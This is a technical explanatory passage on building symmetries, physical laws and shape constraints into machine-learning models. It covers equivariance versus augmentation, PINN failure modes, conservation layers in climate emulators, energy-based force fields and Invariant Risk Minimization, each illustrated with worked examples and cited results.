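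$$\text{error}(f)-\text{error}(\bar f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f^{\perp}(X)\rVert^2\big]$$

where error means expected squared error. For the fitted polynomials, f⊥ is the term with q. Take p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, with a true value of 9 at both 3 and −3. The predictions are 12.2 and 9.8, and their mean squared error is 5.44. Averaging gives 11 at both points and an error of 4, so it removes exactly the 1.44 that comes from q. At the four training points f⊥ is zero and averaging gains nothing.

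For linear regression with d normally distributed inputs, n examples, noise of variance σ² and n > d + 1, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate that averaging the fitted model reduces the expected error by σ² dim A/(n − d − 1). The term dim A is the number of independent ways in which a linear model can violate the symmetry. With 20 inputs and 50 examples, if the order of the inputs is irrelevant, all 20 weights have to be equal, so dim A is 19 and the reduction is 0.66σ². If only the sign of the first input is irrelevant, one weight has to be zero, so dim A is 1 and the reduction is 0.03σ².

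Their formula for fewer examples than inputs shows that training a symmetric model can work better than averaging a finished one. With 100 inputs whose order is irrelevant, 50 examples and no noise, infinitely many linear models fit the examples perfectly. The standard choice is the model with the smallest weights, and its error is half the variance of the labels. Averaging that model removes about half of the error. But a developer who required equal weights from the start would have only one unknown, which a single example could determine.

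### Symmetry and augmentation at scale

Augmentation can teach a network much of the same behaviour, so the choice depends on data, compute and engineering. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated turbulent convection. On rotated test flows, augmentation reduced the error of a standard U-net by 69%, and a rotation-equivariant version reduced it by 73%. On flows with altered velocities and temperatures, the reductions were 63% with augmentation and 81% with an equivariant network. But both networks were small, and a larger one trained on more data might learn the symmetry well enough to make the special design unnecessary.

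Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, at training budgets of 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. They used simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, each model had to predict their positions at the next.

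The data efficiency experiments used a budget of 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still did better.

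It also had about half the standard model's loss at every compute budget. In the fitted curves, the standard model's loss falls as compute to the power −0.268, so it would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The two models' curves have similar slopes, so the advantage doesn't clearly grow or shrink within the range tested.

Counting operations rather than training time favours the equivariant model, though. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal operation count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and that their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. A real project could therefore lose much of the thirteenfold saving. The study also covers only one task, and its largest compute budget is about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used.

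Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in a symmetry grows with scale. They trained models on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The loss fell as a power of compute, and the exponent depended on the architecture.

| Architecture | Geometric information | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
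|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

The slopes also improved in this order when the researchers measured training time instead of operations. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting but left the exponent at about 0.14. A loss term that penalised errors on five rotated copies of each molecule did not improve the exponent either, and multiplied the compute per example by six.

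Symmetry alone cannot explain these differences. EGNN is fully equivariant, yet its exponent is much closer to the unconstrained model's than to eSEN's. Within eSEN, raising the order of the features from 2 to 4 improved the exponent, although the model is equivariant to rotations at either order. Richer geometric features probably account for much of the gain, and equivariant designs make such features practical. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test frame averaging or standard poses, which could have helped separate the effect of symmetry from that of richer features.

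Some prominent developers have chosen not to build symmetry into the architecture. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, uses a non-equivariant design with data augmentation. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures. This engineering decision about one system doesn't contradict the comparisons at equal compute, but it shows that a first-rate geometric model can work without built-in rotational symmetry. Orb, a force-field model, is also non-equivariant.

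*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) compares VoxMol, a convolutional molecule generator trained with random rotations, with an equivariant version, E3NN. Each model generated new molecules from a given one, once with the starting molecule in a fixed position and once with it at several angles.

| Model | Parameters | Stable molecules, fixed / rotated start | Distinct molecules, fixed / rotated start |
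|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN | 0.5 million | 41% / 41% | 95% / 95% |
| VoxMol | 111 million | 72% / 71% | 57% / 57% |
| VoxMol | 28 million | 67% / 64% | 77% / 81% |
| VoxMol | 7 million | 53% / 49% | 90% / 92% |

The large augmented model generated about the same mixture at every angle, while the smaller ones changed slightly, though the differences were small compared with the variation between starting molecules. Models of all sizes had learned the simpler task of reconstructing rotated molecules consistently from noisy versions, but that consistency did not fully carry over to generation. VoxMol's internal representations of one molecule at two angles also differed considerably. Nowara and colleagues suspect that the network stores parallel solutions for different angles, which would explain why it needs so many parameters.

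VoxMol had over 200 times as many parameters as E3NN, so the table does not show that augmentation produces better molecules than equivariance. A larger E3NN would have taken too much compute to train. The practical argument against equivariant designs is that they are slow to train for their size. One pass through the data took 90 minutes for E3NN and two hours for the full-size VoxMol.

### Where exactness leaks

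The proofs assume that an image is an endless, continuous plane, but a real image has borders. A shift pushes some pixels out of the frame and brings in others, and the zeros that networks usually add around the border reveal where the edge is. Cohen and Welling therefore claim that convolution commutes with shifts only "up to edge-effects".

Sampling breaks the symmetry more. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping every second value. From the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 this keeps 0, 0, 0, but after a shift of one pixel it keeps 1, 1, 1. This is one reason convolutional classifiers can change their answers after a one-pixel shift, as they did in Azulay and Weiss's tests. Rotations other than quarter turns also require estimating values between pixels. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on one type of network, the special designs reduced the equivariance error by 80% for rotation and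 65% for changes of scale. The measured error was zero for added velocity and for magnitude, which need no resampling.

A network can also cover only part of an infinite group. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that marks brain tumours in MRI scans and uses its filters at four sizes: 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The network covers scales between these values only approximately and has no guarantee below 0.729. Augmentation with random sizes improved its results on rescaled scans, which the proof above rules out when the symmetry is exact. With augmentation, its markings overlapped with the doctors' markings better than an ordinary network's did at every scale tested, by 0.02 to 0.03 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

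Rounding is usually the smallest source of symmetry error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That can change the result when, for example, a score lies almost exactly on the decision threshold or two standard poses are nearly tied. A test of an "exact" symmetry therefore needs a small tolerance. The Lie derivative can measure the symmetry errors that remain in a finished network.

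### When the real symmetry is only approximate

A symmetric architecture cannot represent an asymmetric function. If the true function is x² + 0.1x, the best even function is x², and its predictions at 3 and −3 are each off by 0.3 however many examples the developer collects. The restriction can still reduce error when data are scarce. Elesedy and Zaidi's split of a function into symmetric and asymmetric parts shows that forcing symmetry on a fitted model helps whenever its estimate of the asymmetric part is worse than assuming that part is zero. In this example, removing the asymmetric term by averaging improves a model that estimates the coefficient 0.1 as 0.25 but worsens one that estimates it as 0.15.

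A symmetry often fails because the model lacks an input. Gravity points down, so falling objects do not behave the same way in every direction. Brehmer and colleagues supplied the direction of gravity as an input that turns with the scene, which makes the symmetry exact again. Wang and colleagues note that boundaries and outside forces must transform together with a fluid. The developer can also choose a smaller symmetry group, as Nowara and colleagues did when they left out reflections because a molecule's mirror image can have different properties.

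Researchers cannot always measure everything that breaks a symmetry. Coasts, winds and the Earth's rotation give ocean currents preferred directions, but Wang and colleagues' rotation-equivariant U-net still did better on ocean data than an ordinary U-net. Its error in predicting how the flow's energy is distributed across eddies of different sizes was 0.42, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary U-net and 0.79 for that U-net trained with rotation augmentation.

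A developer who doubts a symmetry can check it without training a second model. Averaging a trained model's predictions over the symmetry group cannot increase its expected squared error if both the true function and the distribution of inputs are symmetric. If averaging clearly raises the error on a large held-out set, at least one of these assumptions is false. The true function may lack the symmetry, or it may have the symmetry while the data contain only one orientation, so that the average includes predictions for angles absent from the training data. The developer can distinguish these cases by collecting some correctly labelled examples at other angles.

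## Adding physical laws and shape constraints

A symmetry relates a model's outputs for different inputs, whereas many physical laws restrict the output for a single input. For example, the rain that falls from a column of air must come from water that was in the column or entered it. A developer can impose such a law as a soft constraint, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss, so the law holds only approximately. A hard constraint builds the law into the model's calculations, so it holds for every input and any parameter values.

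### Penalising violations of an equation

The best-known soft constraint is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which developers use mainly to solve differential equations. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns an estimate û of some quantity there, such as the concentration of a dye in a moving fluid. If the fluid moves at constant speed β and the dye does not spread, the true concentration u satisfies the convection equation

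$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0$$

Apart from a term for the boundaries, the training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(\hat u(x_i,0)-u_0(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\Big(\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial x}\Big)^2_{(x_j,t_j)}$$

The first sum compares the network's output with data, here the known initial concentrations u₀. The second measures how far û is from satisfying the equation by averaging the squared residual over randomly chosen points. The network can therefore train without measurements from later times.

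A small average residual does not guarantee a small error at any given point. Let r be the residual and e = û − u the error. Subtracting the true equation from the network's version gives ∂e/∂t + β ∂e/∂x = r, and following the fluid from its starting position gives

$$e(x,t)=e(x-\beta t,0)+\int_0^t r\big(x-\beta(t-s),\,s\big)\,ds$$

The error at a point is the starting error plus the residual accumulated along the path that brought the fluid there, whereas the loss averages over all paths. Suppose r is 1 in a narrow strip that moves with the fluid and covers 1% of the space, and 0 elsewhere. The mean squared residual is 0.01, but after one unit of time the error in the strip is 1. If the dye concentration never exceeds 1, an error that large makes the prediction there useless.

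Some equations also amplify small errors. The reaction equation du/dt = ρu(1 − u) describes a population growing towards a limit of 1. A network that returns 0 everywhere satisfies this equation exactly, so its residual is zero. If the true starting value is 0.01 and ρ is 10, the network's data loss is 0.0001, but the true population has passed 0.99 by t = 1.

### Why the training fails, and what repairs it

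Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested PINNs on equations simple enough to have known solutions. One was the convection equation, starting from a sine wave. Another combined the reaction equation, where ρ = 5, with diffusion of strength ν. They averaged the results over at least ten random seeds. The errors below are relative to the size of the true solution.

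| Equation | Error with ordinary training | Remedy | Error with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | Gradual increase of β | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | Gradual increase of β | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | Gradual increase of β | 5.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 2 | 51% | One time step after another | 1.2% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 5 | 94% | One time step after another | 2.4% |

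For convection, the remedy was to train the network on a slow flow and use its parameters as the starting point for training on a faster one, repeating this until β reached the target. For reaction–diffusion, the remedy was to train the network on a short stretch of time and use its prediction at the end as the starting state for the next stretch. Neither remedy changed the network's architecture, so the network could already represent a good solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it.

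Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failures to the penalty. When they plotted the loss around the trained parameters, the surface was smooth for slow convection and rugged for fast convection, where the optimiser got stuck at a high loss. Lowering the penalty weight λ made the surface smoother but produced solutions that violated the equation.

Derivatives add to the difficulty by amplifying small errors. A ripple of 0.001 sin(100x) in the network's output is too small to matter, but its second derivative reaches 10. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) found that high-order derivatives in the equations amplify noise in the network's predictions, which contaminates the gradients, especially early in training. It replaced the fixed penalty with a constrained optimisation method and reported errors several orders of magnitude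 lower on benchmark problems.

In another kind of failure, the residual falls almost to zero but the solution is still far from the truth. A common explanation was that the optimiser had settled in the wrong valley of the loss surface. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that the bad and the true solutions lie in the same valley and that training stops too early. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so rounding can keep the optimiser from detecting the last improvements in the loss. The paper recommends 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about sixteen digits and are standard in conventional equation solvers. If this explanation is right, developers can fix some failures by switching to FP64. They still cannot judge the error from the loss, because the strip in the dye example has the same small loss at any precision.

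### Conservation by construction

The epidemic model in the first section has three shares that must add up to 1. A network that predicts the susceptible share s and the infected share i, then computes the removed share as 1 − s − i, cannot violate this constraint. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to several laws at once. If n linear laws connect p outputs, the network predicts p − n outputs directly, and a fixed final layer solves the laws for the rest. The training loss includes all p outputs, and its gradients pass through the final layer, so the network also learns from errors in the outputs that layer computes.

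Beucler and colleagues tested this on the representation of clouds in climate models. These models divide the atmosphere into cells typically tens of kilometres wide or more, which is too coarse for individual clouds, so they need a rule for how clouds move heat and water within a column of air. The researchers trained networks to supply this rule, using 42 million samples from a finer simulation of a planet covered entirely by ocean. Each network took 304 numbers describing a column and returned 216, subject to conservation of energy, water, and two kinds of radiation.

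The network with the final layer conserved all four quantities to within about a billionth of a percent, and its mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. The unconstrained network violated the laws more than a linear regression could. When a penalty replaced the final layer, increasing its weight reduced violations but increased prediction error.

Enforcing a conservation law exactly forces the errors in its terms to cancel. If a network puts too much heat at one height, other errors in the energy budget must offset the excess. The total that appears in the energy law therefore became more accurate, but the individual terms did not consistently improve. The final layer computes some outputs from the network's direct outputs. Errors in the direct outputs accumulate in this step, so the computed outputs were less accurate. Giving them more weight in the loss could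 correct this.

Other laws concern derivatives, and developers can often enforce them by having the network predict a different quantity. For example, a two-dimensional flow of water must have zero divergence, meaning as much water leaves any small region as enters it. If the network predicts a function ψ(x, y) and the developer computes the velocity as (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x), the divergence is ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any smooth ψ. *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks* (2020) gives a general version of this construction and reports that it outperformed penalizing violations in the loss.

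### Forces from a learned energy

The same approach makes molecular simulations conserve energy. A network predicts the potential energy V of a set of atoms from their positions, and software differentiates it to obtain the force on each atom j:

$$\mathbf f_j=-\frac{\partial V}{\partial \mathbf r_j}$$

If the atoms move around and return to where they started, V returns to its original value, so the forces have done no net work. A network that predicts forces directly does not guarantee this, even if the forces rotate correctly with the molecule. Several recent models, including Orb, still predict forces directly because differentiating V typically makes predictions take two to three times as long.

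*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compared the two designs on liquid water. The direct model had about 30% higher force error on ordinary test data, but the differences in simulation were far more serious. In a simulation of an isolated system, whose total energy should stay constant, the direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Orb, which had not been trained on this water data set, heated it about ten times as fast.

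When forces come from an energy, moving atom i a little changes the force on atom j in the same way that moving j changes the force on i. Bigi and colleagues measured how far two models violated this symmetry. The asymmetric part of the responses was only 0.4% of the whole for their direct model and 1.5% for Orb, but even a small imbalance can add energy continually because a simulation repeats the calculation at every step. The asymmetry was also relatively large for distant pairs of atoms, which matter for slow collective motions.

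Simulators normally control temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. Bigi and colleagues tried several at a target of 300 kelvin. A gentle one left the water 13 degrees too hot with their direct model and 51 degrees too hot with Orb. A strong one brought the average temperature within half a degree of the target but slowed diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation took longer to reach new arrangements of atoms and lost its speed advantage. Another type of thermostat adjusts only the total kinetic energy and disturbs the motion less. With Orb, it kept the average within about a degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

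Developers can teach a model rotational symmetry by adding rotated examples to its training data, but this approach doesn't work for energy conservation because no transformation of the inputs expresses it. Conservation requires the matrix of force derivatives with respect to atomic positions to be symmetric. Training could in principle penalize asymmetry in this matrix, but computing the penalty requires up to 3N model evaluations for a system of N atoms.

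Bigi and colleagues recommend combining the designs. A developer can first train a network to predict forces directly, which takes little compute, then fine-tune it to predict an energy whose derivatives match the forces. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh recommend the same sequence for large force-field models. A simulation can then use the combined model's direct forces for most steps and correct them with its energy-based forces every eighth step. In a simulation of water, this gave results almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation and took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

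### Monotone networks

A shape constraint, such as the rule that risk never falls as the dose of a poison rises, restricts how the output varies with an input without giving an equation for it. A network can satisfy this rule by construction if it computes the risk from the dose d and the patient's other characteristics z as

$$f(d,z)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma\big(w_j d+g_j(z)\big),\qquad a_j\ge 0,\; w_j\ge 0$$

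where σ is a function that never decreases and the g_j are unrestricted networks. The derivative with respect to d is Σ a_j w_j σ′(w_j d + g_j(z)), and no term in it can be negative. To keep the weights positive during training, the developer can store a number v_j and use w_j = exp(v_j). The choice of σ also matters. With the common activation max(0, u), the curve can only become steeper as the dose rises, so the risk cannot level off. An S-shaped σ avoids this.

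The constraint also holds for doses higher than any in the training data, so models that satisfy it cannot disagree about the direction of the effect there. But two monotone networks that fit the same records can still predict very different risks, such as 20% and 90%, for twice the largest recorded dose.

### Obeying a law and still predicting wrongly

Developers often justify physical constraints by claiming that they improve predictions for unfamiliar conditions. For conservation laws, a weight on a spring provides a simple counterexample. Let x be its position and v its velocity, in units in which the energy is (x² + v²)/2, and let a model predict

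$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\omega v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-\omega x$$

The true value of ω is 1. The energy changes at the rate x·ωv − v·ωx, which is zero for every ω, so a model with ω = 1.05 also conserves energy exactly. But it oscillates 5% too fast, and after ten true periods its weight is on the opposite side from the real one. Force models that differentiate a learned energy conserve that learned energy, which may differ from the true one.

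For the climate networks, the four laws leave 212 of the 216 outputs free. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, tested whether these laws help in a warmer climate. They trained three networks, one without constraints, one with a penalty for violating conservation and one that conserved exactly, then applied them to the tropics of the same simulated planet with its surface 4 degrees warmer. All three failed, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of the moisture that clouds add to the air. A network can make this error and still conserve water exactly if it subtracts the excess moisture at other heights or from the rainfall.

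Enforcing conservation laws may help more in simpler systems, because a law removes a larger share of the possible errors when there are few variables. Beucler and colleagues' 2019 paper cites studies in which physical constraints improved generalisation for idealised flows with few variables, and presents its own result as a qualification of those findings.

### Inputs that change less as the climate warms

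The networks failed partly because the warmer air contained more water vapour than any air in the training data. The maximum amount of vapour that air can hold rises by roughly 7% per degree, or about 70% over 8 degrees. Relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour divided by this maximum, stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate, so a network that receives it as an input has to extrapolate less.

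Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rewrote three inputs in this way. They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy that a parcel of air rising from near the surface would have at each height. They also divided the heat carried by evaporation by a measure of how far near-surface air is from saturation, which leaves a quantity that depends mainly on the wind. They chose the transformations by testing networks trained on a cold climate on one 4 degrees warmer, then confirmed them on one 8 degrees warmer.

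The table gives mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴, for networks with the original and the rewritten inputs. The warm simulations are 8 degrees warmer than the cold ones, and the Earth-like simulations include continents and seasons.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original inputs | Rewritten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Same climate | 172 | 169 |
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 2,167 | 422 |
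| Warm ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | 386 | 199 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Warm Earth-like planet | 709 | 292 |
| Cold ocean planet | Cold Earth-like planet | 1,098 | 297 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 |

Both kinds of network did equally well in the climate they were trained on, so ordinary validation gives no reason to prefer either. In the warm climate, rewriting the inputs cut the error by about four fifths. The remaining error of 422 was not much higher than the 362 of a network trained on the warm climate. Relative humidity accounted for most of the gain.

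Extrapolating to a colder climate was easier even with the original inputs, presumably because the higher latitudes of a warm planet resemble the tropics of a cold one. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) had found the same asymmetry with random forests, which average many decision trees. Those forests did well in both climates when trained on both. Training on both is the simplest remedy, but nobody can observe the future climate, and models trained on simulations of it reproduce the simulations' errors. Even when Beucler and colleagues trained on the cold and warm climates together, networks with rewritten inputs had lower error in about 95% of cases.

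In the last row of the table, rewriting the inputs raised the error by a quarter. With dropout and batch normalization, two standard training techniques, the error was instead lower with the rewritten inputs (229) than with the original ones (247). Plain linear regression also had a lower error than the neural network in some tests. With the original inputs, its error was 759 in the warm ocean climate, about a third of the neural network's, and 242 when it went from the cold ocean planet to the Earth-like one, compared with 297 for the network with rewritten inputs.

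Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, made a separate comparison using another atmospheric model, training networks on a control climate and testing them on one 4 degrees warmer. They measured R², the share of the variation that a network predicts. They also tested a method that learns its own transformation by encoding the inputs from both climates and penalising differences between the distributions of the two sets of codes. This method needs inputs from the warmer climate but not the correct outputs.

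| Inputs | R², control climate | R², 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Buoyancy and relative humidity | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned transformation | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned transformation was the most accurate on average, but networks with the hand-written physical inputs varied least across five random seeds. Liu and O'Gorman suggest that different seeds may lead the learned method to different transformations that all align the two climates. Hand-written inputs fix the transformation before training, which removes that source of underspecification. They may also discard useful information, which could explain why the networks using them were less accurate on average.

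### When the law is wrong or incomplete

A hard constraint prevents a model from fitting data that contradict it. Suppose a hospital requires that predicted mortality never fall as blood pressure rises. In its records, mortality is 30% for patients with very low pressure, many of whom are in shock, 5% for those with normal pressure and 15% for those with high pressure. If the three groups are equally large, the monotone prediction with the smallest squared error is 16.7% for everyone. The model can no longer use blood pressure to distinguish between patients, and training it on more patients would not fix this.

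A missing term in a conservation law has a similar effect. Suppose the measured flows through four pipes into and out of a tank should add up to zero, but add up to 8 litres a minute because the tank has an unnoticed leak. The closest prediction that adds up to zero is off by 2 litres a minute for every pipe. A soft constraint gives a sum between 0 and 8. If the loss is (s − 8)² + λs², where s is the predicted sum, the loss is smallest when s = 8/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the predicted sum is 4 litres a minute, which matches neither the data nor the law. The conservation layer that Beucler and colleagues designed assumes that the true values obey the laws exactly, which is a safe assumption for simulation output but less safe for measurements.

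Training data can be inconsistent with a correct physical law. Energies and forces from quantum calculations sometimes disagree slightly, particularly for metals, where the calculations rely on numerical approximations. A model that derives its forces from its energy then cannot match both. Bigi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models that predict the two separately have done better on some data sets with many metals.

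The physical law behind one of the climate inputs, evaporation, is incomplete. Evaporation from the sea rises with the air's capacity for vapour, but evaporation from land also depends on soil and plants. Consistent with this, Beucler and colleagues found the rewritten evaporation input less effective over land.

Before imposing a conservation law, a developer can calculate how far the training data violate it. Random gaps that average out are probably measurement noise. A steady gap, such as 8 litres a minute, means that an instrument is biased or the law omits something. Forcing a model to satisfy the law would then introduce errors into its predictions of individual flows.

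## Learning invariance from several environments

The methods described so far work only if the developer knows in advance what a model should ignore or respect, and often nobody knows. The developer of a model for chest X-rays, for example, may suspect that the images contain clues to the scanner or the ward but be unable to list them. If the images come from five hospitals, the developer can compare the hospitals. A feature that has the same relation to the disease in all five is more likely to predict the disease reliably in a sixth than one whose relation varies.

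Developers usually discard this information when they pool and shuffle the records. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the sources separate and introduced the method of the same name (IRM). Each source is an environment e with its own distribution and expected loss R^e. IRM aims to find a representation, a set of features computed from the input, on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

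### From the aim to a penalty

If Φ computes the features and w turns them into a prediction, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The problem has two levels. The outer level minimises the total loss over Φ and w, as ERM does. The inner level minimises the loss separately in each environment, which rules out any Φ for which a different classifier would have a lower loss than w in some environment. For the usual losses, this constraint means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment where they occur. The invariance is therefore in the relation between features and label, whereas a rotation requirement concerns the model's output.

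In one example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause x₁ influences the outcome y, which influences another quantity x₂. The noise in y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on x₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Only the regression on x₁ alone satisfies the constraint. It is also the causal one, and its predictions stay sensible if someone later sets x₂ to an arbitrary value.

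Solving the two-level problem directly would mean refitting a classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Φ now produces the whole prediction, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ. With the loss ½(Φ − y)², the derivative is the average of Φ(Φ − y).

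One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and compute the predictions, multiplied by w = 1.
2. Divide each batch into two halves, compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to w in each half, and multiply the two derivatives.
3. Add up the losses of all environments, and add λ times the sum of the products.
4. Update the network's parameters with an ordinary gradient step on this total.

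Using two halves avoids a bias. Squaring one noisy estimate of the derivative gives too large a value on average, because the noise gets squared too. The product of two independent estimates is correct on average. In the short program that accompanies the paper, the penalty is weighted 100,000 times as heavily as the loss.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether a digit is below five, but they flipped it at random for a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

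In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, colour is correct in about 65% of cases, so the best predictor under ERM always follows colour. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% at test.

The table shows why IRM should reject colour. The two labels are +1 and −1, the loss is the squared loss above, and the values for the two training environments are listed in order.

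| Predictor | Output | Losses | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | ±0.7 | 0.185, 0.325 | −0.07, +0.07 |
| Shape alone | ±0.5 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0, 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The best output for a predictor based on colour is ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second, so any compromise between them incurs a penalty. For shape it is ±0.5 in both, so there is no penalty. The total objective is 0.51 + 0.0098λ for colour and 0.75 for shape, so shape does better than this colour predictor once λ exceeds about 25. A constant output of zero also has no penalty, but its loss is higher.

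Minimising the loss in the worst training environment, a common alternative, would not help here because colour's loss in its worse environment is 0.325, still below shape's 0.375. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this kind of robust training amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments.

Their reported accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

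| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The original experiment gave IRM some advantage. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), it selected the settings for IRM partly by accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still did clearly better than ERM at test. But choosing among the IRMv1 models by their training objective would have selected one that did notably worse at test than a constant output of zero.

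### When several models fit equally well

Colored MNIST is a case of structural conflict, since ignoring colour lowers training accuracy by about ten points. Whether IRM also helps with underspecification depends on where the models perform equally well.

If clinics in every training city admit patients strictly by blood pressure, the clinic code repeats what the blood pressure reading shows. A rule based on the code then has the same loss and the same penalty in every city as a rule based on the reading, so IRM gives no reason to choose between them. If one city's clinics admit patients on other grounds, the code's relation to heart attacks differs there, and the penalty is higher for the rule based on the code.

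Large networks can also make the penalty useless by fitting the training data perfectly. If Φ equals y on every training example, then Φ(Φ − y) is zero on every example, so all models that fit the data exactly have zero penalty, whichever features they use. This is a problem for the suggestion by Arjovsky and colleagues that IRM might help when a network has more parameters than examples, since such networks tend to settle on simple spurious features.

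Sometimes the data contain more than one invariant relation. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, each of which predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Using both at once would break the invariance, so exact IRM uses only the one with the lower training loss. The first input has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second input, although its loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments, which is no better than guessing.

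### Too few environments

Spurious features can also combine into something that looks invariant. Suppose that two properties of an X-ray, brightness and sharpness, are both spurious. In hospital A, sick patients' X-rays average 1 unit above the midpoint between sick and healthy in brightness and 2 units above it in sharpness. In hospital B, these averages are 2 and 1. The random variation is the same in both hospitals. Neither property has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum averages 3 units above the midpoint in both hospitals, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. A third hospital with averages of 3 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, since it would average 4 there, and no other weighted sum would match in all three.

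Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version for classification with normally distributed features and a linear representation. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, IRM recovers the best model that uses only invariant features, barring exceptional coincidences. Otherwise, some representation that includes spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it. Colored MNIST meets the condition, with two environments and one spurious dimension. A medical image may have hundreds of spurious dimensions, so meeting the condition could require data from hundreds of hospitals, which few developers have.

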